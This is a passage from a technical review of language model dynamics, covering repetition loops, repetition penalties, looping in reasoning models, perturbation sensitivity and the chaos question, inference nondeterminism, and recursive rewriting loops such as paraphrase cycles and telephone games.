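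The usual explanation for self-reinforcement is a pair of attention heads that together copy patterns. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a text that mentions Michael Jordan and later repeats "Michael". A head in an early layer adds to the vector of "Jordan" the information that "Michael" came before it. When the model processes the second "Michael", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the position with this information and raises the probability of "Jordan".

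In a loop, each copy provides another matching position. Suppose each copy gets a quarter as much attention weight as all the text outside the loop combined. One copy then receives 20 percent of the attention, four together receive 50 percent and sixteen receive 80 percent. This simple calculation reproduces both the rise with each copy and the ceiling.

The evidence that induction heads cause copying is strongest in small models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing these heads from an attention-only model impairs its learning from context, but the mechanism is more complex in larger models. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists other possible causes of loops, including neurons in middle layers that detect repetition and neurons in the top layers that promote it. It also describes a possible fallback that involves no copying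 circuit, in which attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks. These explanations are compatible, and loops may well have several causes.

### Getting out of a loop

Farid tried raising GPT-2's temperature whenever a loop began. At a base temperature of 0.3, this reduced the share of outputs that ended in loops from 68 to 6 percent, but 94 percent of the outputs were still repetitive. More randomness changes the next token, but the earlier copies remain in the context and still make repetition more likely.

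Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Chen and Wang showed that their effect on loops depends on whether the penalty can keep growing. With a penalty of at most 3, the probability at which top-p sampling excludes every alternative to the loop's next token rises from 0.9 to 0.9945, and many loops eventually exceed that. A penalty that grows with every repetition eventually makes an alternative available, provided that tokens not yet used keep some minimum probability.

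This analysis exposed a flaw in DRY, a widely used penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the passage being copied. To protect formatting, DRY doesn't count matches across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks. In text with many such marks, the matches stay short, which caps the penalty. Chen and Wang inserted a colon into looping text after every few tokens. With six tokens between colons, 61 percent of the loops that top-p had locked stayed locked under DRY, but with eight tokens only 0.2 percent did. In freely generated text, all 199 loops under DRY had at most seven tokens between such marks.

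An extended version of DRY adds a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, the number with loops fell from 167 to 34, and the number that looped until the limit fell from 150 to 0. The dynamical analysis helped identify which loops would survive and what kind of penalty would end them. But when users asked for verbatim repetition, both versions of DRY cut the success rate from above 90 percent to about 10 percent.

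### Reasoning models that loop

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more opportunities to get stuck. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the rates included:

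| Model | Looping responses |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

"Distilled" means that the model learned from text written by a stronger model, its teacher. Every model looped less often at higher temperatures, and most looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping rate under greedy decoding was 51 percent on the hardest problems and 13 percent on the easiest.

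A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute loops largely to errors in learning. In one case, they took the text that the student OpenThinker3-1.5B had written just before its final loop and had the teacher continue it with greedy decoding. The teacher made progress and did not loop, so whether a text leads into a loop depends on the model as well as the text.

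They propose two ways in which learning errors can cause loops. In the first, a student model can't distinguish the correct step from the others among n possible steps. The teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy backward step, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. At best, the student learns to give each of the n steps a probability of (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each forward step gets 14 percent and the backward step 30 percent, so greedy decoding always picks the backward step.

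Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by training small transformers to find a path through a graph that branches into five routes. With greedy decoding, the models mostly went back and forth between the start and the branching point, and they reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Higher temperatures reduced the looping but did not correct the learned probabilities, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. When the training examples also explored wrong routes, the model's paths at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

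The other cause is errors that persist over time. In a version of the task where all five routes should be equally likely, the model gave some routes slightly higher probabilities and usually favored the same ones when it returned to the branching point. The top-ranked route was the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits. The second-ranked route, which greedy decoding never takes, was the same on 60 percent, so the persistence doesn't come only from the model copying its earlier choices. These errors were small, and sampling at positive temperatures raised accuracy from 44 to about 99 percent.

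A few repetitive texts in the training data can make loops harder to leave. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the model's probability of going back rose toward 1 as a loop continued. This is a reasonable inference from the data, because if an ordinary text goes back with probability 0.3 each time and a looping text always does, a text that has gone back six times in a row is more likely than not a looping one. The same inference may explain part of the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured.

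Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. All the models in this selection write out their reasoning:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
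| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops were about as common in models without reasoning training as in models with it, and some persisted at temperature 1. They may not always be errors, because the decimals of a fraction such as 1/7 repeat forever. Statement loops are a clearer sign of a trap, and they were rare in models without reasoning training. The two closed models did much better than the open ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

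Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and model size, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. The two results are easier to reconcile when models are compared within the same family. In both Qwen families in the table, statement loops become rarer as model size increases, but the differences between families are larger than the differences due to size.

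Farid's measurements seem to conflict with this, because larger Pythia models needed higher temperatures to leave a loop. The temperature at which half of the loops survived 16 cycles rose from 0.43 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.64 for the one with a billion. But these measurements cover only loops that had already started, so larger models may still enter loops less often.

Generated text can also start repeating ideas before it repeats exact wording. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences of reasoning texts by their internal vectors and found that the sequence of groups became periodic before the wording did. They call this cycling through the same few ideas in different words a "semantic attractor". They did not test whether a disturbed text returns to the same ideas, so "attractor-like" is more accurate.

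Farid observed similar circling in Qwen3-0.6B on 18 grade-school math problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. At temperature 0.2, no output contained an exact loop, but 13 of the 18 reached the limit while the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words. Counting only verbatim loops therefore underestimates how often reasoning models get stuck.

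## Sensitivity to small changes, and whether it is chaos

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so two runs from exactly the same state should produce the same text. If the starting states differ slightly, the texts often match for a while and then diverge. Chaos requires this kind of sensitivity together with bounded motion, and several research groups have concluded that language models are chaotic.

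### How two runs separate

Jaca and colleagues worked with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers and 1,536 components per token vector. They gave it prompts such as a request to review propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They added a random displacement with a total length between 0.00025 and 0.0005 to the vectors that represent the prompt (its embeddings), then generated text with greedy decoding.

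About 90 percent of the pairs of runs diverge in the same way. At first both runs produce the same tokens and differ only in their internal vectors, where the difference may shrink. Then one token differs. It becomes part of the context for everything that follows, and the distance between the runs jumps and soon levels off. The estimated Lyapunov exponent across tokens is negative until the jump, so an exponential curve generally fits the distance poorly. The researchers therefore also record the first-divergence time, the number of tokens before two runs first produce different ones. This time varies widely between pairs.

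They believe that attention amplifies the difference in hidden states until it changes a token. But the runs could also separate without the difference growing. Under greedy decoding, a small difference changes the chosen token only when the top two logits are nearly tied. If the difference stays the same size and is enough to change 1 token in 200, the runs will separate after 200 tokens on average, with wide variation.

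These two explanations predict different effects of shrinking the perturbation. If a difference of initial size δ grows exponentially at a rate λ per token, it becomes visible after about ln(1/δ)/λ tokens, so a perturbation one tenth the size delays the separation by a fixed 2.3/λ tokens. If the difference doesn't grow, a perturbation one tenth the size changes the outcome of about a tenth as many near-ties, so the runs take about ten times as long to separate. In the main experiments, the largest perturbation was only twice the smallest, which is too narrow a range to decide between the two explanations.

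Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back attention could reach. With a window of one token, no difference could spread, so the runs never separated. With other very short windows they separated almost at once, and with long windows they separated after a delay. With intermediate windows they never separated, because the prompt slid out of the window and left only generated tokens, which were identical in both runs.

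The researchers conclude that attention carries the perturbation forward. This must be true, because no other operation connects different positions in the text, but it doesn't show that the perturbation grows along the way. The intermediate case also shows that writing tokens erases small differences. With the full context available, the model rereads the altered prompt at every step, and each time the alteration can change which token is chosen if the top candidates are nearly tied. The perturbation therefore acts more like a permanent change of input than a small change in a starting state.

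### What each part of a layer does to a difference

Jaca and colleagues computed the Jacobian of each part of a layer to find where differences grow. They got similar results in a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

The feed-forward block stretched some small differences in every layer. The average squared stretching factor for randomly oriented differences was above 1 in all but the first few layers. STARS penalizes this same quantity in looped models. The researchers also derived an approximate formula for this average from the sizes of the weight matrices and the activity inside the block. The formula closely predicted the measured values in most layers, though it covers only one block at a time.

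For attention, let X hold the token vectors, A the attention weights, and W the product of the value and output matrices of one head. A small change δX changes the output by

δY = (δA)XW + A(δX)W.

The term with δA comes from tokens attending to different places, and the other term from the old weights averaging the changed vectors. The weights come from the softmax formula, whose Jacobian for one token's weights a is

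diag(a) − aaᵀ.

This matrix never stretches a change in the scores by more than 1/2. Two tokens with equal weights reach that bound, while weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give a factor of about 0.02. Any enlargement must therefore come from the operations around the softmax. The scores are products of two token vectors, and the weights multiply the value vectors, so larger vectors produce larger changes at both steps.

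Over the whole text, attention's largest stretching factor was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly as √N with the number of tokens N. Jaca and colleagues attribute the amplification to the changing attention weights, but fixed weights can also produce growth of this kind. If all N tokens attend only to the same token, a displacement of length 1 in that token is copied to all N outputs. The combined displacement then has length √N, although it is no larger than 1 in any single token.

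Root-mean-square (RMS) normalization divides a vector x with D components by its root-mean-square size, |x|/√D. Leaving out the learned scale factors, its Jacobian is

J = (√D/|x|)(I − xxᵀ/|x|²).

The bracket removes the part of a difference that points along x, and the factor in front rescales the rest. For x = (3, 4) that factor is √2/5, or about 0.28. Jaca and colleagues compare normalization to the folding that keeps chaotic systems bounded.

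The comparison is only partly right. When |x| is less than √D, the factor is above 1 and normalization enlarges differences. Normalization also rescales the vector by the same factor as the difference, so a difference shrinks relative to the vector's length only along x, one of 1,536 directions. Normalization keeps the input to each block bounded but does little to bring neighboring states together.

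With the residual connection, the Jacobian of the whole step is I + J_F, where J_F is the Jacobian of the normalization and the block together. The identity matrix I carries every existing difference forward, including the part along x that normalization removed from the block's input.

The researchers displaced one token's vector and followed the resulting difference through complete layers. The difference grew quickly at first, stayed level through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to the initial displacement (fitted exponent 0.993 ± 0.007). Any smooth function responds this way to a small enough displacement, so proportionality is not a sign of chaos.

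The proportionality broke down for very small displacements because of rounding. In the 16-bit format used, neighboring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. A displacement of 0.0004, spread evenly over just one token's 1,536 components, changes each by about 0.00001. Rounding may therefore have removed or distorted much of the perturbation in the text experiments, and it probably affected when the runs separated.

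### Exponents across layers and loops

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, adapted the Lyapunov exponent to a finite stack of different layers. If a very small difference δ_m at layer m becomes δ_n at layer n, their quasi-Lyapunov exponent is

λ_{m,n} = (1/(n − m)) ln(|δ_n|/|δ_m|).

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2-14B, a 40-layer model, on the sentence "Cats are animals". They changed one component of one token's vector and measured the resulting change in each component one layer later. The resulting changes were mostly smaller than the original change in shallow layers and often larger in deep ones, so they conclude that the deep layers contain chaotic regions.

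Comparing single components can be misleading. If a change of 1 in one component spreads to all 5,120 components at half that size, every component counts as convergent, but the full difference vector is 36 times as long. The vectors also grew by about 8 percent per layer through most of the network, so a difference with an exponent of 0.075 only keeps pace with them. The result conflicts with that of Jaca and colleagues, who saw differences grow fastest in the first layers and shrink in the last. Since the models and measures differ, neither result refutes the other, but together they give little support for a general rule about depth.

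In another experiment, Li and colleagues zeroed the 5 percent of activations with the smallest magnitude in every layer. Accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20 percent. They interpret this as sensitivity to initial conditions, but the change altered the update rule at every layer, which can damage even a system that isn't chaotic.

Lyapunov exponents are easier to interpret in looped models, which apply the same rule at every step. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, computed them for looped attention models, mainly on Sudoku puzzles. They also proved a bound on the stretching factor of one loop. If every token vector has length at least R before normalization, the factor is at most

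(g/R)(1 + ηs),

where g is the largest learned scale factor in absolute value, η the step size and s the largest stretching factor of attention. Normalization thus limits growth when vectors are long.

In these experiments, normalization brought the exponents close to zero, and only normalized models reached high accuracy. The most successful models had a largest exponent of about 0.1. At that rate, a small difference grows by 11 percent per loop, or about fivefold over the 16 loops used in training. Models with an energy function, like the one behind the clustering theorems, had negative exponents and lower accuracy.

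Normalization could improve accuracy and lower the exponents independently, so the correlation doesn't show that exponents near zero improve accuracy. Better evidence is that accuracy rose when a penalty was added in training to keep the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix near 1. A penalty that pushed the models toward having an energy function reduced accuracy. But the models had no feed-forward blocks, causal masking or positional encoding, so their exponents may not be typical of language models.

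### Different answers to the same prompt

Online services often give different answers to identical prompts, even at temperature zero, because computers round after each addition and the result can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 together and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but starting with 1 and adding them one at a time gives 1, because each small number is lost to rounding.

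A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the software divides long sums into blocks, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause of variation in outputs. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), they attribute the variation to server load, which changes the batch size from moment to moment.

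*The Unseen Variable* describes a test in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to the same prompt, sent 1,000 times at temperature zero. The fix is to make the operations batch-invariant, which *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines as giving bit-for-bit the same output for a request regardless of the batch's size, its other contents or the request's position in it. With batch-invariant versions of the main operations, all 1,000 answers in the same test were identical.

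This slows matrix multiplication by about 20 percent and works only within one type of GPU, the processor that runs the model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) extends the guarantee across GPU types by restricting all arithmetic to one standardized operation.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware and batch size matter. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. On the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, the standard deviations across configurations were:

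| Number format | Accuracy, R1-distilled Qwen 7B | Answer length, R1-distilled Qwen 7B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Answer length, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 9.2 points | 9,190 tokens | 1.7 points | 211 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.7 points | 5,990 tokens | 0 | 48 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FP16 is a more precise 16-bit format, and FP32 uses 32 bits. The distilled model writes out its reasoning and could use up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other model, so its answers could diverge over a longer stretch of text. Since FP32 needs more memory, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32.

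Their example of a divergence involves a near-tie. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the second, both had about 46.65 percent, with "have" slightly ahead. The gap between the two logits was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could account for the change.

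The FP32 results are also evidence against exponential growth. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that under BF16, reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens. BF16 rounding errors are at most about 1 part in 256. If such an error grew exponentially to full size in 100 tokens, an FP32 error, which is 65,536 times smaller, would do so in about 300. Yet the FP32 results on AIME did not vary, although the answers ran to thousands of tokens. Errors that stay small fit these results better, because in FP32 they would change the choice between nearly tied tokens about 65,000 times less often.

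### Rounding that resembles chaos

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, reach a different conclusion. They made tiny changes to the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B and divided the change in the final vector by the change in the input. They describe three regimes. The smallest changes disappear in rounding and leave the output identical. Somewhat larger changes produce erratic jumps, which the researchers call chaotic, and still larger ones produce the response that the Jacobian predicts.

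As the perturbation increased in very small steps, the median ratio of the change in the final vector to the step size was zero, but the mean was between about 260,000 and 9 million. Most steps changed nothing, and a few caused a jump. The jumps were small in absolute terms, since the final vector never moved by more than 0.015, but dividing them by a tiny step gives a huge ratio. Rounding to whole numbers can give equally large ratios, and it isn't chaotic. Moving from 0.4999999 to 0.5000001 changes the rounded value from 0 to 1, a ratio of 5 million.

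Their remedy supports this interpretation. In one direction, a single measurement gave a ratio above 900, although the Jacobian allows at most 615. After they averaged 100 measurements with small random noise, the estimate settled near 600. The excess sensitivity therefore came from the arithmetic, not from the function that the network approximates. This sensitivity can still change the text. When Islam and colleagues constructed a near-tie between two tokens, perturbations no larger than 0.00000001 in each of two directions made the higher-scoring token switch back and forth, and about 16 percent of neighboring points on their grid had different higher-scoring tokens.

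### The case for and against "chaos"

The best argument for calling this chaos is that greedy generation follows a deterministic rule and keeps its states bounded, yet tiny changes can lead to a different text. Jaca and colleagues found this pattern with several distance measures, and in both sentence embeddings and the model's own vectors. They argue that jumps are normal for sensitive systems with discrete states.

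They also looked for the fractal structure typical of chaotic attractors. They used the correlation dimension D₂, defined so that the share of pairs of points closer than ε grows approximately as ε^{D₂}. D₂ is 1 for a line, 2 for a filled surface, and often a non-integer for a chaotic attractor. After the first layer, the trajectory resembled random points, while after the last its dimension was far below 1,536. Because the value depends on the distance measure, the researchers treat it as a sign of structure and not as an exact fractal dimension.

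Short runs also limit the dimension this method can measure. A run of 3,096 tokens, the length of their context window, has about 4.8 million pairs of points. If ε grows tenfold, the number of close pairs can rise at most from 1 to 4.8 million, so a dimension measured over that range can't exceed 6.7, whatever the true value. The contrast with random points shows that the last layer organizes the vectors, as expected in a model that predicts text, but it doesn't show that the motion is chaotic.

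Their plots of when the trajectory returns near an earlier state are also ambiguous. They contain many short diagonal lines, like those in plots of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Each line means that two stretches of the run stay similar for a while and then separate, which also happens whenever a text reuses a phrase.

Strict chaos concerns arbitrarily small differences over unlimited time. Two different token sequences can't be arbitrarily close, and greedy decoding with a finite context window must end in a cycle. A finite-time version of chaos could still apply, but it would require a small difference to grow exponentially before the first token changes. The text experiments, on one small model with perturbations near the limit of 16-bit precision, did not show this. The evidence therefore supports sensitivity to small changes, but not chaos.

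### Committees of models

Small differences can also grow across turns when several models discuss a decision. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), committees of five models debated policy questions for 20 rounds. In each round, every model argued its case and stated its preferences among three options. The researchers averaged the preferences within each committee and measured the mean distance D(t) between repeated runs at round t. They used the slope of ln D(t) over rounds 3 to 20 as an empirical Lyapunov exponent.

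They ran one set of committees on a single GPU with fully deterministic settings, so exact repeats were identical. They ran each question in its original wording and in 19 reworded or reformatted versions with the same meaning. In nearly all of the 12 scenarios, the committees moved apart over the rounds, and they often reached different decisions. When the models instead judged once and independently, wording often mattered less, especially in the most fragile scenarios. Deliberation therefore seems to enlarge the differences wording creates.

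Another set of committees used commercial models at temperature zero and received exactly the same prompt each time. One health-policy scenario gave these exponents, from which one can calculate the growth in distance over the 17 rounds:

| Committee | Exponent per round | Growth in distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| Same model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
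| Different models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Growth this modest is hard to distinguish from a steady, non-exponential drift apart. Every member also receives the question again in each round, so a change in its wording affects every round of the debate, like the altered prompts of Jaca and colleagues. Shimao and colleagues present the exponent as a practical measure of instability and do not claim to have proved chaos.

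When the committees could see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, the exponent fell in all four scenarios tested. This suggests that small differences grow partly because the committees reread earlier arguments.

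## Models that rewrite their own output

Debating models build up a transcript, but the simplest loop across turns keeps only the latest text. A model receives a text X_t and an instruction, such as to paraphrase it, and its output becomes the next input:

X_{t+1} = M(X_t).

When a model repeatedly rewrites its own output, the model, instruction and settings stay the same at each step, so the update rule is autonomous apart from the randomness of sampling. The state is just the latest text, which need not grow, so the same state can occur again. If the model samples from its full vocabulary, a small set of recurring texts can be at most metastable, as in ordinary text generation.

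### Fifteen rounds of paraphrasing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The wording tended to alternate between two versions, even though there were many other ways to express the same thing. In an example from GPT-4o-mini, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9. The sentences from rounds 7 and 9 differ only by the word "simple".

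To detect such cycles, they used an edit distance d, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their periodicity score is

τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_{i−2}),

where T_i is the text after round i. The English scores included 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.71 for Mistral-7B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

A text that stopped changing would score 1, so a high score doesn't prove a cycle. In a cycle of period 2, texts two rounds apart must also be more alike than texts one round apart. The researchers' charts of the distances between all pairs of rounds show this pattern, with even rounds resembling one another and odd rounds doing the same. The results are averages over many texts, so we don't know what share entered a cycle.

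The alternation persisted when Wang and colleagues chose one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they switched among four models. With GPT-4o-mini, it persisted at sampling temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5, although the texts varied more. Higher temperatures produced nonsense. A prompt that demanded varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered the score for paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, texts two rounds apart had an average distance of 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

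### Why the wording alternates

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to the models' growing confidence in a few phrasings. The perplexity of each paraphrase, given the text before it, fell over the rounds, and the paraphrases a model sampled for the same text became more alike. They also measured the reverse perplexity, that of the earlier text given the later one, which started high and fell until it was about equal to the forward perplexity.

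Growing confidence explains why the wording settles, but not why it alternates. A model that always returned its input unchanged would be just as confident, but the text would stay at a fixed point. The instruction to paraphrase rules this out because it requires a different text. If the model's most likely paraphrase of A is B, and its most likely paraphrase of B is A, the wording alternates. The low reverse perplexity is evidence that B leads back to A. This account is also consistent with another experiment, in which each paraphrase had to differ from each of the two preceding texts. The cycle then had period 3, the shortest that this instruction allows.

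The model receives only the latest text in each round, so the cause must differ from that of repetition within one generation, where earlier copies stay in the context and make another copy more likely. Different models also seem to share the preferences, because other models' paraphrases became increasingly predictable to Llama-3-8B over successive rounds. This would explain why switching models did not break the cycle.

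The experiment's design probably made the cycles more regular. In each round, Wang and colleagues sampled ten paraphrases and continued with the most probable one. When they continued with a random one instead, periodicity fell with little loss of meaning. It also fell when they chose the least probable one, but the meaning changed more. These results support a role for confidence, but also suggest that taking the first paraphrase each time would produce a weaker cycle.

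Even a confident model is unlikely to return to exactly the same long text. GPT-4o-mini's perplexity on paragraphs was 1.19, which corresponds to a typical probability of 84 percent per token. Over 100 tokens, these probabilities multiply to about 1 in 36 million. A low sampling temperature makes an exact repeat more likely, but the cycle is still more accurately described as an alternation between two groups of similar texts.

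### Polishing, translating and negating

Wang and colleagues found similar scores for other tasks with GPT-4o-mini: 0.86 for polishing a text, 0.83 for making it clearer, 0.87 for translating it back and forth between English and Chinese, and 0.65 for switching between formal and informal style. They propose that cycles arise whenever a task is invertible, meaning the previous text can be reconstructed from the new one.

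Two of these tasks have period 2 by design. A translation loop alternates between two instructions, so every second text is in English whatever the model does. The high score shows only that the English and Chinese versions each stop changing much. The rule is autonomous, meaning the same at every step, only if a full round trip counts as one step, and the text approaches a fixed point of that round trip.

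A loop between an image generator and a captioning model has the same structure as a translation loop, so one should compare pictures with pictures and captions with captions. Because a caption leaves out most of a picture's detail, we expect this loop to lose information about its starting point faster than a translation loop does.

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) compared two instructions that differ more sharply. Each ran in a loop for 50 steps on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, starting from the same sentence about the power of music to connect people. One asked the model to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning exactly. The other asked for a one-sentence summary and then an abstract negation of its main idea.

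Tacheny converted each sentence into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measured similarity on a scale calibrated to human judgments. In the rewriting loop, similarity between successive sentences ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original sentence settled near 0.75. In the negation loop, similarity between successive sentences was mostly 0.2 to 0.6, and similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2. Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory, and concludes that the prompt determines which behavior occurs.

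The evidence does not establish that the rewriting rule is "contractive." A contractive rule brings different starting points closer together, and Tacheny used only one starting sentence. That sentence also kept changing as it was rewritten. It grew from 11 words to 27 and gained a "profound, shared emotional experience" absent from the original. The number of stable phases depended on the threshold for counting sentences as similar, with five at the strictest setting, two at the middle one and one at the loosest. These results show that the sentence stayed on topic, but don't show that it reached an attractor.

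The result for negation also depends on the measure. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* describes a summarize-and-negate loop with GPT-4o-mini that settled into a fixed template, a summary followed by its opposite, while keeping content from its starting text. The two loops used different models and measures, and a text's form can stay stable while its meaning keeps changing, so the results need not conflict.

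### Telephone games

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains in which each model instance received only the previous one's text and had to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The three tasks, six models, 20 starting texts and five repetitions gave 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. They tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

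For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final = I + s · initial.

If we apply this rule repeatedly with s between −1 and 1, the value approaches I/(1 − s). They call this limit the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. With I = 1 and s = 1/2, the rule is again x → x/2 + 1, with a fixed point at 2 and a strength of 1/2. Here, each step of the rule represents a chain of 50 rewrites.

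Every combination of model, task and property had such an attractor. This is unsurprising for toxicity and positivity, because both have a limited range and the starting texts were chosen to cover it. The differences in strength are more informative. Attraction was strongest when the models continued the text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. Another experiment varied only how much freedom the instruction gave, and it confirmed this order. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell quickly to near zero.

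The fitted line can be misleading about where texts end up. In both Llama models, the final positivity values formed two separate groups, and a single line may place the attractor between them, where there are few texts. A slope near zero also shows only that the average final value doesn't depend on the starting value, and the final values could still be widely scattered. This may partly explain why a higher temperature appeared to strengthen attraction when Llama-3-8B rephrased texts or took inspiration from them. Still, the position that Perez and colleagues estimated from the first ten steps predicted the positivity of texts after 50 steps reasonably well.

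Their results also show that looking at only one step can give the wrong impression of a model. In the inspiration task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

These experiments suggest that the outcome depends mainly on how much of the input a task preserves. Rephrasing keeps the meaning, so the text stays near its starting topic and only the wording settles into a pattern. When a model continues a text instead, the original content can disappear, and the model's own tendencies then determine what it writes. The wording may stop changing or alternate between versions, depending on whether the instruction requires a change each time and whether the model tends to reverse that change in the next round.

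### How to test for an attractor

One can test whether a recurring end state is an attractor by starting runs from many different texts and by disturbing runs that have settled. Sampling complicates both tests because two undisturbed runs from the same text can also end differently, so the experimenter has to measure how often this happens and use that rate as a baseline.

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* applies this approach to GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.8. One loop continues a text and appends each output to it. A second replaces the text with a paraphrase, and a third replaces it with a summary and negation. In a fourth, the model plays both a curious user and a helpful assistant. To compare end states, the study embeds the recent text and sorts the embeddings into 12 clusters.

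For the test with many starting points, it ran between 450 and 1,350 runs of each loop and trained a classifier to predict the final cluster from the tenth step. The prompts came in families, such as philosophical questions or practical advice. The classifier did much worse on families that were absent from its training data:

| Loop | Accuracy, familiar families | Accuracy, new families |
| --- | --- | --- |
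| Continue and append | 80% | 73% |
| Paraphrase and replace | 90% | 60% |
| Summarize, negate and replace | 91% | 63% |
| Dialog | 60% | 34% |

The end state of a paraphrase loop was therefore predictable largely because the loop kept its starting topic. The appending loop's end state depended less on the prompt family. Its texts clustered by style, such as sentimental stories, policy essays or tutorials, which is the study's best evidence that different starting points can lead to the same end state.

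In their paraphrasing experiments, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of disturbances by editing 5 percent of the text after every round. This lowered the periodicity score from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms, 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and 0.62 with swapped words. If they compared the edited texts, the edits could account for much of the decline, since two texts with separate 5 percent edits can differ by about 10 percent. The results suggest that the cycle tolerates small changes. But because the edits never stopped, we don't know whether the text would have returned to its old pair of phrasings after a single disturbance.

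### How much text it takes to redirect a loop

The dose-response experiments inject a passage into the loop once, at step 15 of 30. In the main experiment, the passage comes from another run of the same loop, so it looks like a natural part of the text. The appending loop keeps only the latest 12,000 characters.

Without an injection, two runs from the same start ended in different clusters 34.7 percent of the time. When one of the two runs received an injection, they ended in different clusters 42 percent of the time with 20 injected tokens and 67 percent with 400. The rate passed 50 percent at roughly 40 tokens, but with only five prompt families, the 95 percent confidence interval is 8.5 to 242 tokens. The largest increase over the baseline was 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens, so about half of the switching at that length would have happened without an injection.

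Content mattered as well as length. In a smaller experiment, a passage from another run caused switching in 54 percent of cases, an off-topic paragraph in 24 percent and random words in 18 percent. The last two rates are below the 34.7 percent baseline, which came from a different experiment with its own clusters, so each experiment needs a separate baseline.

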